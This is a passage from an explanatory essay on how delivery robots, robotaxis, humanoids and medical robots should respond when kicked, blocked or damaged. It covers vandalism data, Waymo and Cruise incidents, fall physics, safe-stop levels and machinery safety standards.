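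A delivery that Marvin held up for 15 minutes would count as a success if the food eventually arrived. The completion rate also leaves out attacks on robots that are parked or returning empty. Companies watch this rate closely for commercial reasons. According to Sacra, Coco's management puts human couriers' reliability at roughly 95 to 98 percent but thinks robots need to approach 99.9 percent, because refunds for a few cold or missing meals can wipe out the profit.

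Even if vandalism is rare per trip, each robot can encounter it often. A robot that makes ten deliveries a day would face vandalism about once every five days at Kiwibot's rate, and about once every ten days at 1 percent. The Business Times reports that the United States has roughly 5,000 delivery robots, so how they respond to vandalism matters even if almost every meal arrives.

Public records give an incomplete picture of attacks on street robots. Philadelphia police spokesperson Jasmine Reilly said officers don't know about robot abuse unless somebody reports it. Chicago has created a category for delivery robots on 311, its non-emergency service line, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. But that category collects residents' concerns about the robots, not reports of attacks on them.

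### When people are inside the robot

Stopping a delivery robot mostly delays a meal, but passengers in a stopped robotaxi can be left within reach of an attacker. One evening in January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes and screamed at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot". SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) relays what one passenger, Doug Fulop, told The New York Times. The car would not move while the man was so close. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside, and neither the passengers nor the company could or would drive the car away. It left only when the man was distracted and stepped back far enough. Police arrived later and confirmed the details.

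The stopping rule protected the attacker from the car but also let him decide how long the passengers stayed. Fulop told the Times that being trapped there "can't be the policy", and he stopped using Waymo at night.

Another passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, drew a different conclusion after five people on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. He said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet. The car's cameras were also recording. A locked, stationary car may be a reasonable shelter from unarmed people, but it would be a poor one in a fire. Protesters in Los Angeles burned five Waymos in 2025.

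SFist asks whether the car should have tried to get away from Fulop's attacker even at the risk of hitting him. If the road behind was clear, the car might have been able to avoid that risk by backing away slowly. It could also have called the police automatically when the punching began. Reversing would not have helped Sorman-Nilsson, because his attackers were on every side.

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A crowd can also stop one without meaning to. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco among heavy traffic, pedestrians and unexpected road closures, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Some ran out of battery, and Waymo needed its roadside crew and tow trucks to clear them. One car caught fire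 after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Nobody reported an injury. Waymo said it was working on its handling of major traffic disruptions.

If a car stopped by a crowd runs out of battery, it shuts down and can't drive away when the crowd leaves.

### Blocked emergency services

Emergency crews had to move stuck Waymos on at least six occasions in the months before March 2026, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a second-hand account. One car failed to get past slow traffic near a roadside fire in Redwood City, despite help from remote staff, and a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about half an hour after the call. Fox News also reported that a Waymo blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

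At a San Francisco hearing on 2 March, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, complained that emergency crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Waymo replied that it had trained more than 30,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars and could now call in extra staff during a crisis. It declined to say how often its own roadside teams had to intervene.

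Waymo's remote staff have limited power to end a stop because they advise the driving software but do not steer the car. Blasting News puts their number at about 70, in the United States and the Philippines. Their advice can also be wrong. American transport investigators described a remote worker telling a Waymo to continue past a school bus with its warning lights flashing.

The Redwood City case suggests a better remedy, since the officer could drive the car manually. Fulop and his friends could not, perhaps sensibly, because a drunk passenger could also use a control meant for a frightened one. But a manual mode for emergency crews only helps once someone has reached the car and has time to move it.

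Delivery robots can obstruct emergency crews too. In Arizona, one stopped near a house during an armed police operation and stayed until the police had finished. The officers had to change how they entered. According to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*, the robot's owners said it had behaved as planned by stopping and waiting safely. The plan was safe only in that the robot did not run into anyone, and it left an obstacle beside an armed operation.

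These situations will probably become more common as robotaxis spread. Waymo is expanding to 15 US cities and beyond, and its cars keep encountering situations to which they have no set response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### If the machine always gives way

Marvin could hold up a robot for 15 minutes because she knew it would not run her over. In 2016, Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted that the same knowledge would change how people behave around self-driving cars. His paper, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares a pedestrian crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

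Pedestrians usually give way to cars, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. If a self-driving car reliably stops, pedestrians can step out whenever it has room to brake. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares riding in such a car to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

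A small table of seconds lost, using invented numbers, shows why. A person and a robot reach a narrow gap at the same time, and each can wait or go. Waiting loses 5 seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing 100.

| | Robot waits | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Person waits** | Person −5, robot −5 | Person −5, robot 0 |
| **Person goes** | Person 0, robot −5 | Person −100, robot −100 |

If the robot always waits, only the first column matters. The person loses 5 seconds by waiting and nothing by going, so they go every time. If the robot instead goes with probability q, the person loses 100q seconds on average by going and still loses 5 by waiting. Waiting is then better for the person whenever q is above 5 percent. If a collision were as bad as losing 10,000 seconds, waiting would be better whenever q was above 1 in 2,000.

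Charles Fox and his colleagues developed this idea into a method for controlling vehicles. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara et al., 2018), they concluded that if each side can judge the other's intentions only from its position, the best strategy for both must include some chance of a collision. They suggested that other kinds of signal could reduce that chance.

Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides the approach into squares and turns. On each turn, the vehicle and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If the vehicle is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian x squares, their choices lead to one of four new positions:

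| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | (y − 1, x − 1) | (y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Vehicle fast** | (y − 2, x − 1) | (y − 2, x − 2) |

The software starts at the crossing point, where the outcome is known, and works backwards, calculating the value of each earlier position from the four positions that can follow it. In the solution, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer. One of them almost always gives way in time, but there is a small chance that neither does.

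In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the model with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. They limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s and had the pedestrians take small steps to slow them by a similar factor. The vehicle moved only while a safety operator on board held down a switch. Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a real conflict over who would go first. Pedestrians won 57 percent of these conflicts and the vehicle won 43 percent.

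The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best if they considered a collision at the crossing point no worse than losing three seconds. People clearly care more than that about avoiding injury. Soni and Fox suggest that the participants trusted the operator to prevent a collision, and were partly avoiding the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close.

The operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if no operator had been there as a safeguard. Three stops are very little evidence, but they fit Millard-Ball's prediction that people take more liberties with a machine when they know it will stop.

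A robot that sometimes refuses to give way would be hard to justify on a pavement. Suppose a fleet has a million encounters in which either the robot or a person must give way, and the robot keeps moving in 1 of every 2,000, or 500 times. If 1 in 100 of the people in those 500 encounters has not noticed the robot and steps out anyway, the fleet hits five people. The people hit would often be small children, people with poor sight or people looking at their phones.

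A robot that didn't give way to pedestrians would also break the law in some places. Pennsylvania requires delivery robots to yield to them, and operators who break the rules risk fines of $25 to $1,000, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026).

Soni and Fox's research suggests that the vehicle could come uncomfortably close to people instead of deliberately hitting them. But Gordon-Washington kicked a robot that came too close, and Shumailov wanted to. A tactic meant to stop people from exploiting the robot could provoke them to attack it, and a frail pedestrian might fall while stepping back.

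### Making obstruction costly without force

A delay, a fine or a remote operator could deter people from blocking a robot without the robot having to move. Whether these work depends on whether someone wants to get past the robot or to stop it.

A small delay can deter someone who is only in a hurry. In the first table, a pedestrian who goes first saves 5 seconds. If the robot stops where it is and the pedestrian loses 6 seconds walking round it, waiting becomes the better choice. Stopping uses no force, but the robot then blocks other people, including wheelchair users who may have no room to go round it. A delay is also unlikely to deter Marvin, because it is the purpose of her protest and she enjoys the conversations it starts.

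A fine will deter someone from stopping a robot only if the chance of being fined, multiplied by the size of the fine, is greater than what the person gains from stopping it. If someone values the fun at $5 and the fine is $100, the authorities would have to catch more than one offender in 20. If they caught only one in 200, the fine would have to exceed $1,000.

People who vandalize robots probably have a low chance of facing consequences, partly because companies choose to keep it low. Kashani told The Business Times that Serve very rarely calls the police and does not want to use their resources on vandalism. The cameras could identify more offenders, as in Hollister, but pursuing them all would take up the company's time, damage its goodwill, and mean more surveillance of everyone else on the street.

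Penalties can encourage people who want attention. Marvin plans to contest her charge and keep blocking robots, and according to Infobae she hopes the attention from her arrest will start a wider debate. The Sacramento attackers also wanted an audience. Fines are more likely to deter someone who kicks a robot on the way home from a bar, though that person may not think about fines.

A remote operator can help without punishing anyone, by speaking to the person blocking the robot, calling for help or sending the robot another way. If the robot turns round after a minute and takes the next street, the person has less to gain from blocking it, and the customer's meal is only slightly late. A determined person could follow the robot, but most probably wouldn't bother. Remote help is much less useful for a robotaxi in a crowd, which may have nowhere to go, and advice from Waymo's remote workers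 has not always freed a car.

People can obstruct these robots without penalty, but they don't do it constantly. Even Kiwibot's figure implies that 98 percent of deliveries had no reported vandalism. Most people gain nothing by delaying a stranger's delivery, so they leave the robot alone without being threatened. The figure doesn't refute Millard-Ball's argument, because companies don't count pedestrians who cut in front of a robot as vandals. His argument applies best to busy crossings and event crowds, where many people each have a small reason to go first.

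Millard-Ball's remedies concern the street rather than the machine. Cities could put up fences and penalise jaywalkers to keep vehicles moving, or accept slower vehicles and give pedestrians more of the street. Some politicians already side with pedestrians. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Philadelphia lawmakers want to regulate the robots, which critics say take up too much of the city centre's crowded pavements. In Chicago, Alderman Daniel La Spata effectively barred Coco and Serve from his ward after more than 80 percent of residents who answered a survey opposed the robots.

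## When is stopping more dangerous than carrying on?

Pavement robots and robotaxis have four or more wheels, so they stay upright when they stop. A humanoid that loses power may fall on the person beside it, so it needs a safer way to stop. A robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient out of bed may not hurt anyone, but it leaves the patient suspended, and somebody needs to take over the lift.

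### Why a balancing robot falls when the power goes

A motionless object stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by the points where it touches the ground. A hospital cart meets this condition whether its motors are on or off. A humanoid has only two feet, and its legs bend unless something holds them straight, so its motors have to make small corrections constantly. When it walks, its centre of mass spends much of each step outside the foot on the ground, and it avoids a fall only by getting the other foot down in time.

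Cutting the power stops a humanoid robot from correcting its balance. The robot collapses if its joints have no brakes, and locks in whatever pose it had reached if they do. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), the humanoid study group of IEEE, an engineering association, notes that braking every joint and switching off is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm. The group argues that engineers have to assume a humanoid's locked pose is unstable.

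The study group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models and found an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. A rough estimate of the danger treats this average robot as a uniform rod that topples from upright, with its feet as the pivot. Its centre of mass starts at half its height, 0.815 m, and ends on the floor. The energy released is

E = mgL/2 = 66 × 9.81 × 0.815 ≈ 530 joules

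where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the height. Just before the robot lands, all this energy is in its rotation, which for a rod pivoting at one end is ½ × (mL²/3) × ω², where ω is the rate of turning. Setting the two equal gives ω = √(3g/L), and the head moves at

v = ωL = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s

That is about 25 km/h. A loose object dropped from the same height would land at about 21 km/h (5.7 m/s). The head of a toppling rod lands faster because the slow-moving lower half passes some of its energy to the upper half.

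By comparison, the same robot walking at 1 m/s has 33 joules of kinetic energy. Cutting the power to remove that energy could release 16 times as much.

The fall is also quick. If the rod starts at rest, leaning 5 degrees, it takes about 0.8 seconds to reach 30 degrees and another 0.4 seconds to reach the floor. A healthy adult who is watching might step aside in that time, but a patient with a walking frame almost certainly wouldn't.

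A real robot that crumples lands lower and more slowly than a rod, and friction in its gears absorbs part of the energy. The rod is a better model for a robot with locked joints, and it can understate the danger from a top-heavy robot or one already moving forwards. According to the study group, all but two of the makers cover their robots in metal alloy, carbon fibre or hard plastic, and a collapsing robot could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

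The group's example of a safety zone is a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for the robot's direction of travel. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, a humanoid walking down the middle could hit somebody standing against either wall.

A power cut is therefore a poor response to a kick. The kick pushes the robot off balance, and the cut takes away its means of recovering. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans writes that a category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, removes a walking humanoid's ability to catch itself or come down under control. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety systems, so he has a commercial interest in replacing simple stops with elaborate ones, but his argument here rests on physics.

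An emergency stop pressed by hand has the same effect. If someone had cut the power to the dancing robot at the Haidilao restaurant, the three employees holding it would suddenly have had to support its weight.

### Kneeling, stepping and falling under control

The IEEE study group sketches a scale for how robots behave after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The table's last column is inferred from what each response involves.

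| Level | What the robot does | What must still work after the blow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to all components | Nothing |
| 1 | Brakes its joints to take energy out of the motion | The brakes |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Motors, joint sensors, controller and power |
| 3 | Observes its surroundings and moves to a safe state | The same, plus cameras and planning software |
| 3-1 | Does this even after the main power source fails | The same, plus a backup supply |
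| 4 | Always moves so that a collapse would not endanger anyone | Nothing at that moment, but it must have tracked people reliably beforehand |

The gentler responses in the middle of the table depend on many parts that a kick might have damaged. A humanoid therefore needs more than one response, and it has to check what still works before choosing the best descent available.

Kneeling before switching off is one of the simpler options. If the average humanoid kneels so that its centre of mass drops to 40 cm, a later collapse can release only about 260 joules, roughly half as much as a fall from standing. Its knees and toes also give it a larger base of support than its feet do, so it may be able to switch off without falling. If the motors, sensors and computer need 500 watts for three seconds (invented but plausible figures), kneeling uses 1,500 joules, or about 3 percent of a phone battery's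 charge. A separate small battery could therefore power the descent, provided it can deliver the energy fast enough. The battery would not help if the kick had broken a cable to the knee or disabled the sensor that measures which way is up.

A robot can also recover by stepping. Researchers calculate the capture point, the spot on the ground where the robot must put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, its distance ahead of the centre of mass is

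d = v√(z/g)

where v is the robot's speed after the shove and z is the height of its centre of mass. For the average humanoid, √(z/g) is about 0.29 seconds. A shove that sets the robot moving at 0.5 m/s therefore requires a step of about 14 cm, and one that sets it moving at 1 m/s requires 29 cm. At 2.5 m/s the distance is 72 cm, which is probably too far for a quick step by a robot of that size. It would need several steps, or it would fall.

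A robot kicked from behind has to step forward to its capture point to avoid falling, and a bystander may already be standing there. The study group warns that balancing movements can create new hazards even when they prevent a fall. A quick recovery step could also look like an attack, as it may have in the Saratov video. Once the robot has stepped into a stable stance, it still needs power to hold that stance.

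When a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still control how it lands. *SafeFall* (2025) adds two pieces of learned software to a Unitree G1. A small neural network monitors the robot's movements and predicts when a fall has become unavoidable. A second program then takes over the motors to limit damage to the robot. The researchers tested it on falls off a step, backward and sideways falls, and falls caused by a rope while the robot ran at 3 m/s. But a robot that throws out an arm to protect its head could hit a child, and nothing in the software's training goal discourages this.

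Padding needs no power or software, so it works even when a kick has disabled everything else. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes repeated falls by a PM01 humanoid, some of them caused by cutting its power. Without protection, one or two falls cracked its housing, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors. With soft protectors, it fell and recovered more than thirty times in a row with no visible damage, and the median impact pressure dropped from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals. These were impacts with the ground, so they don't show how badly a padded robot would hurt a person, but padding should help at least a little.

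Level 4 requires the most of the robot before anything goes wrong. If someone comes close, the robot stands still in a pose that would make it fall away from them. This works for one person, but if a group surrounds the robot and kicks it from several sides, it has no empty direction to fall in.

Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on what it is doing at the time. It may be able to freeze with both feet on the ground, but in mid-stride it may need to finish the step first. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) applies machine learning to this problem. A learned model is far harder to verify than a relay that cuts the power, which is one reason ISO is drafting a separate standard for robots that balance.

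For now, an undamaged humanoid that is kicked should probably regain its balance, kneel or sit where the floor is clear, and only then cut power to its legs. If it can't, it should fall in the least harmful way its working parts allow.

### Work that somebody has to take over

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, distinguishes basic safety from essential performance. Basic safety concerns direct physical hazards such as electric shocks and burns. Essential performance covers clinical functions that a machine must not simply drop, because their loss, or degradation beyond limits set by the manufacturer, would create an unacceptable risk.

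Switching off a ventilator removes the risk of electric shock but leaves its patient unable to breathe. The manufacturer therefore has to identify functions whose loss would be dangerous, set limits for them, and control the risk of losing them, including when a single part fails. For intensive-care ventilators, the more specific standard accepts an alarm instead of ventilation within set limits, because staff who hear the alarm can ventilate the patient by hand.

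The same reasoning applies to robots that are not medical devices. A designer has to establish which functions must continue after a blow, for how long, and who can take over.

**A robot holding a load** must keep its grip. The IEEE study group cites an ISO technical report under which a robot should not drop its load when it loses power. A gripper held shut by springs needs no electricity to do this. A suction gripper needs a reserve of vacuum, which eventually leaks away. Keeping the grip may be enough for a fixed arm, but a humanoid must also keep its legs working, because if it falls, the load falls too. The robot usually has to keep working for a few seconds, until it can put the load on a shelf or the floor. A spring-closed gripper also keeps hold of a trapped hand, so it needs a manual release.

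A robot that shuts down while holding a patient must still support the patient's weight and have a way to lower them. Brakes can hold the weight if the robot has a wide, stable base. The patient might be safe in the air for a few minutes, but a sling presses on the body and a frightened person may struggle, so they can't be left there until a technician arrives. Conventional patient hoists can be lowered manually when the power fails, and a lifting robot needs the same feature so that trained carers can take over.

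A humanoid that is lifting someone would be much more dangerous to stop. The IEEE study group expects future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed, and notes that the current standard for collaborative robots does not cover this. It also quotes IEC 63310, a standard for robots that assist people at home, under which robots that are neither wheeled nor worn "should have the ability to finish their intended tasks". This is nearly the opposite of a rule to shut down when attacked. It makes sense if a confused relative starts hitting a robot while it is carrying an elderly person, because shutting down could make the robot drop them.

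A surgeon controls a surgical robot from a console, and the robot's arms hold instruments that pass into the patient through small cuts. If the arms went limp, their weight could pull on the patient's body. If an instrument let go of a blood vessel it was clamping, the patient could bleed. So the arms must hold still, the clamp must stay closed until somebody decides to open it, and the camera picture should stay on if possible. This has to last for minutes, until the bedside staff can remove the instruments safely. The surgical team takes over by restarting the robot or finishing the operation by hand.

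*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analyses 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. They included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. In about 3 percent of all cases, staff interrupted the operation to restart the system, and in about 7 percent they switched to surgery without the robot. A report doesn't prove that the robot caused an injury, and many problems go unreported, so these figures can't give a reliable failure rate. But they show that staff sometimes have to take over from the robot in the middle of an operation, and hospitals have to prepare for this.

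Attacks on surgical robots during operations are rare, but an assistant might well bump into one of the robot's arms, and the force could resemble a deliberate shove. If the robot responded by cutting all power, it would turn a harmless bump into an emergency.

A **powered exoskeleton** is a motorised frame that a person wears, for example to walk despite paralysed legs. The wearer can't step away from the machine or catch themselves with their legs if it fails. They will fall if its knees suddenly go limp, and may topple after a moment if the knees lock, particularly in mid-step. The knees therefore have to keep supporting the wearer until the person is seated, which might take a few seconds beside a chair and much longer in the middle of a road. A damper that lets the knees bend slowly would provide some of this support without power. The wearer would provide the rest with crutches, ideally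 with a companion's help.

A person who shoves an exoskeleton also shoves its wearer. If the machine shut down in response, it would complete the assault.

The hospital medicine cart from the earlier example can stop when attacked, but it must alert the ward, keep the drawer locked against the attacker, and let authorised staff open it, with a mechanical key if the electronics fail. How quickly staff must learn of the problem depends on how soon the patient needs the drug and how long a replacement takes. If the patient needs the dose within 40 minutes and the pharmacy takes 25 to prepare and deliver another, staff must find out within 15 minutes.

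A message sent as the cart stops easily meets that deadline. Something like the ventilator rule would be enough for this robot. The cart must either deliver the drug on time or raise an alarm early enough for someone else to deliver it. If the cart stops communicating, the hospital's own system should raise the alarm.

### What a minimal risk condition is

BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British national standards body, defines the term as a stable, stopped condition that a self-driving vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when it can't continue its trip. It may be unable to continue for reasons such as a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or conditions outside those the system can handle.

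A car that stops in a tunnel after a fault may meet the definition of "minimal risk" even if it could have reached a lay-by. A Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) essay suggests ranking the possible stopping places, from where the vehicle already is, through narrow and wide shoulders and car parks, to the entrance of a hospital emergency department. Some official texts now include such distinctions. UN working documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, list stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes. According to the site, a later draft replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is probably more accurate, because it doesn't imply that the risk is as low as it could be.

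The Stanford essay also distinguishes the condition a vehicle can attain from the one people should expect of it. If a broken driveshaft leaves a car stuck in its lane, no driver could do better, so the two conditions are the same. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the software can do, but a car with working sensors could have reached the shoulder. The essay counts this as a failure of the driving system, even if a forgivable one.

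This distinction is useful for robots that people attack. If a thrown bottle breaks a delivery robot's only camera and the robot stops across a wheelchair ramp, the company could say that the robot did the best it could. That may be true of the damaged robot, but the company could have predicted that a robot on the street would get broken, and a second camera might have let it reach the edge of the pavement. Without the distinction, any stop would count as minimal risk, however poor the design.

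### When the car should have stayed where it was

Requiring a robot to always move to a better place before it stops can be dangerous, as a crash in San Francisco shows.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses two investigation reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The driverless car began braking just before it reached the woman, hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath, and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

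The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response to a collision partly by the location of the impact. It wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so it tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion and made a wheel spin, which put the software into a degraded mode. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m). Her lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them. She survived with severe injuries.

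Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Judging by how quickly the staff connected, the car might have blocked the lane for less than a minute before they understood that it had to stay put.

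Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the lane partly because the public had criticized robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic. If so, Cruise responded to a common nuisance with a rule that was dangerous in a rare emergency. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the update would have kept the car still. In its recall notice, the American road safety regulator NHTSA warned that moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

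When the car finally stopped, a tyre was resting on the woman's leg. The emergency crew still asked the remote staff to keep the car there until the crew could free her. Moving a vehicle off a trapped person is sometimes right, but somebody who can see the person has to direct it.

The Cruise crash shows that driving away from an attacker can be dangerous, though in most other respects it seems a better response to abuse than shutting down. A child who has been hitting a robot may be clinging to it when it drives off, and a man who has kicked a cart may have lost his balance and have a foot under it. Koopman concludes that a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be under it, is unambiguous. Some of the Cruise car's sensors had a poor view of the area right next to and beneath it, and a delivery robot can have the same blind spot. After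 a blow, a robot that cannot rule out that somebody is caught should stay still, call an operator, and move only when the operator has looked.

Before Doug Fulop's Waymo could have backed away from its attacker, a remote worker would likewise have had to confirm that nobody was behind the car or caught against it.

### Comparing the options in each phase of a task

These cases don't support a general rule to stop or to carry on. A robot that has been hit can stop at once, finish its current step, or hold its position while somebody takes over. The least harmful choice depends on what the robot was doing when it was hit.

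A simple calculation compares the first two choices. Let S be the chance that stopping here seriously injures somebody. Let r be the chance per second that carrying on does so, and T the number of seconds until the robot reaches a point where it can stop harmlessly. Carrying on is the safer choice if

r × T < S

Suppose a robot on a stable base is lowering a patient into a chair and needs another 6 seconds to finish. Suppose also, using invented figures, that stopping immediately has a 5 percent chance of seriously injuring somebody, and each further second of movement has a 0.1 percent chance. Finishing then carries a 0.6 percent risk, so the robot should finish. The same would be true if it needed up to 50 seconds.

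A kick can damage the robot enough that it should no longer finish the task. If a damaged sensor raises the risk of movement to 1 percent per second, the six seconds needed to finish carry a risk of 6 percent. The robot may be able to hold the patient still until carers arrive. If they need two minutes and holding carries a risk of 0.02 percent per second, the total risk is 2.4 percent, which is lower than for either alternative.

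The table extends the example to the whole transfer. All the figures are invented chances of a serious injury.

| Phase when the blow comes | Stop at once | Finish the step | Hold and hand over | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the patient, arms empty | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.02% | Stop |
| Patient in the air, robot undamaged | 5% | 0.6% | 1.2% | Finish lowering |
| Patient in the air, sensor damaged | 5% | 6% | 2.4% | Hold and call carers |
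| Patient seated, arms still around them | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | Open the arms, then stop |

A full version would also weigh injuries by how serious they are and count everyone who might be hurt, including the attacker. If his hand is in the lifting mechanism, finishing the step could crush it, and r becomes very large.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and a robot shouldn't estimate them in the second after a kick. The manufacturer can work through the phases in advance with the robot's users, and store a response for each phase and a fallback in case of damage. The robot then only has to detect which phase it is in and which of its parts still work. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes existing software that does something similar for humanoids that fall during a task. It identifies the phase the robot had reached, then restarts the movement, resumes it from the middle or plans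 a new one.

Manufacturers may be tempted to exaggerate the harm of stopping, because a robot that carries on earns more money. Bivans argues for layered responses partly on the grounds that conservative safety systems restrict productive work. Lost productivity should not count towards S, and a blocked lane should count only if the delay puts somebody at risk, for example by holding up an ambulance. If the figures are too uncertain to tell which of two options is safer, the robot should take the one that relies on fewer working parts. For a cart, that usually means stopping, but even the simplest safe option for a humanoid in mid-stride requires its legs to keep working for another second or two.

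The safest response to a kick depends on where the hospital cart is in its trip. In the pharmacy, before anyone has loaded it, it can stop and even switch off. In an open corridor, it should stop but keep its radio on while the ward arranges for somebody to collect the drug. If it is halfway through the doors of a lift that a resuscitation team needs, it should roll a metre clear, provided its sensors or a person on the spot can confirm that nobody is caught against it. At the ward, if a nurse is already reaching into the open drawer, it should keep its wheels locked and the drawer open until she has taken the medicine out.

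## How is the stop specified in designs, standards and law?

A manufacturer that wants a hospital cart to stop in a corridor but roll clear of a lift doorway must specify this precisely enough for engineers to build it and inspectors to check it. Engineers usually identify how the machine could hurt somebody, then work towards a numerical target for how reliably each protective feature must work. ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks, sets out this method, and European law follows nearly the same steps.

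### From a kick to a requirement

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a manufacturer first defines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use that the instructions do not intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer then lists the hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and decides which risks it must reduce.

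A kick may not count as misuse, because a passer-by who kicks a cart isn't really using it. Riding on the cart or hanging a bag on it fits the definition better. But the Regulation also covers "foreseeable abnormal situations" and requires control systems to withstand unintended external influences. Caregivers and pedestrians have kicked robots often enough that a manufacturer would struggle to argue that kicks are unforeseeable.

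The manufacturer must first design the hazard out if it can, then add protective devices against any remaining risk, and only then rely on warnings. For a cart, this means starting with a low top speed and a rounded body, then adding a bumper and a protective stop, and finally a "do not kick" sticker.

A protective stop is a safety function, because the risk of injury rises as soon as it fails. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, includes a chart for deciding how reliable such a function must be. The designer judges whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it. These judgements determine the required Performance Level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The table applies the chart to the hospital cart, using illustrative judgements.

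| What could happen | Injury | Exposure | Could the person avoid it? | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cart keeps rolling after it touches somebody | Serious | Often | Usually | d |
| It restarts with a foot under it | Serious | Rarely | Hardly ever | d |
| It rolls down a ramp after losing power | Serious | Rarely | Usually | c |
| The drawer closes on a nurse's fingers | Slight | Often | Usually | b |

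People can disagree about these judgements. A patient with a walking frame can't step aside, which would raise the required level in the first row to e. If the manufacturer made the cart so slow and light that it could only bruise somebody, the stop would need only level c for the same patient. Changing the cart this way is usually cheaper than making the electronics ten times more reliable.

### How reliable the stop has to be

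Each Performance Level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour of operation, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. IEC 62061, a second standard for machinery, instead uses Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), a scale that overlaps with Performance Levels. SILs come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL |
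|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

At the weaker end of level d, a cart would run for an average of a million hours, or 114 years without a break, before its stop failed dangerously. For a fleet of 1,000 carts, each running ten hours a day, level d allows between 0.4 and 3.7 such failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because a self-test would usually find the fault before the cart next needed to stop for someone.

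Commercial robots already reach this level. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to level d. To earn a level under ISO 13849-1, a system must have a low enough failure rate and also meet requirements for its structure, its ability to detect its own faults, and its resistance to a single event that disables several parts at once.

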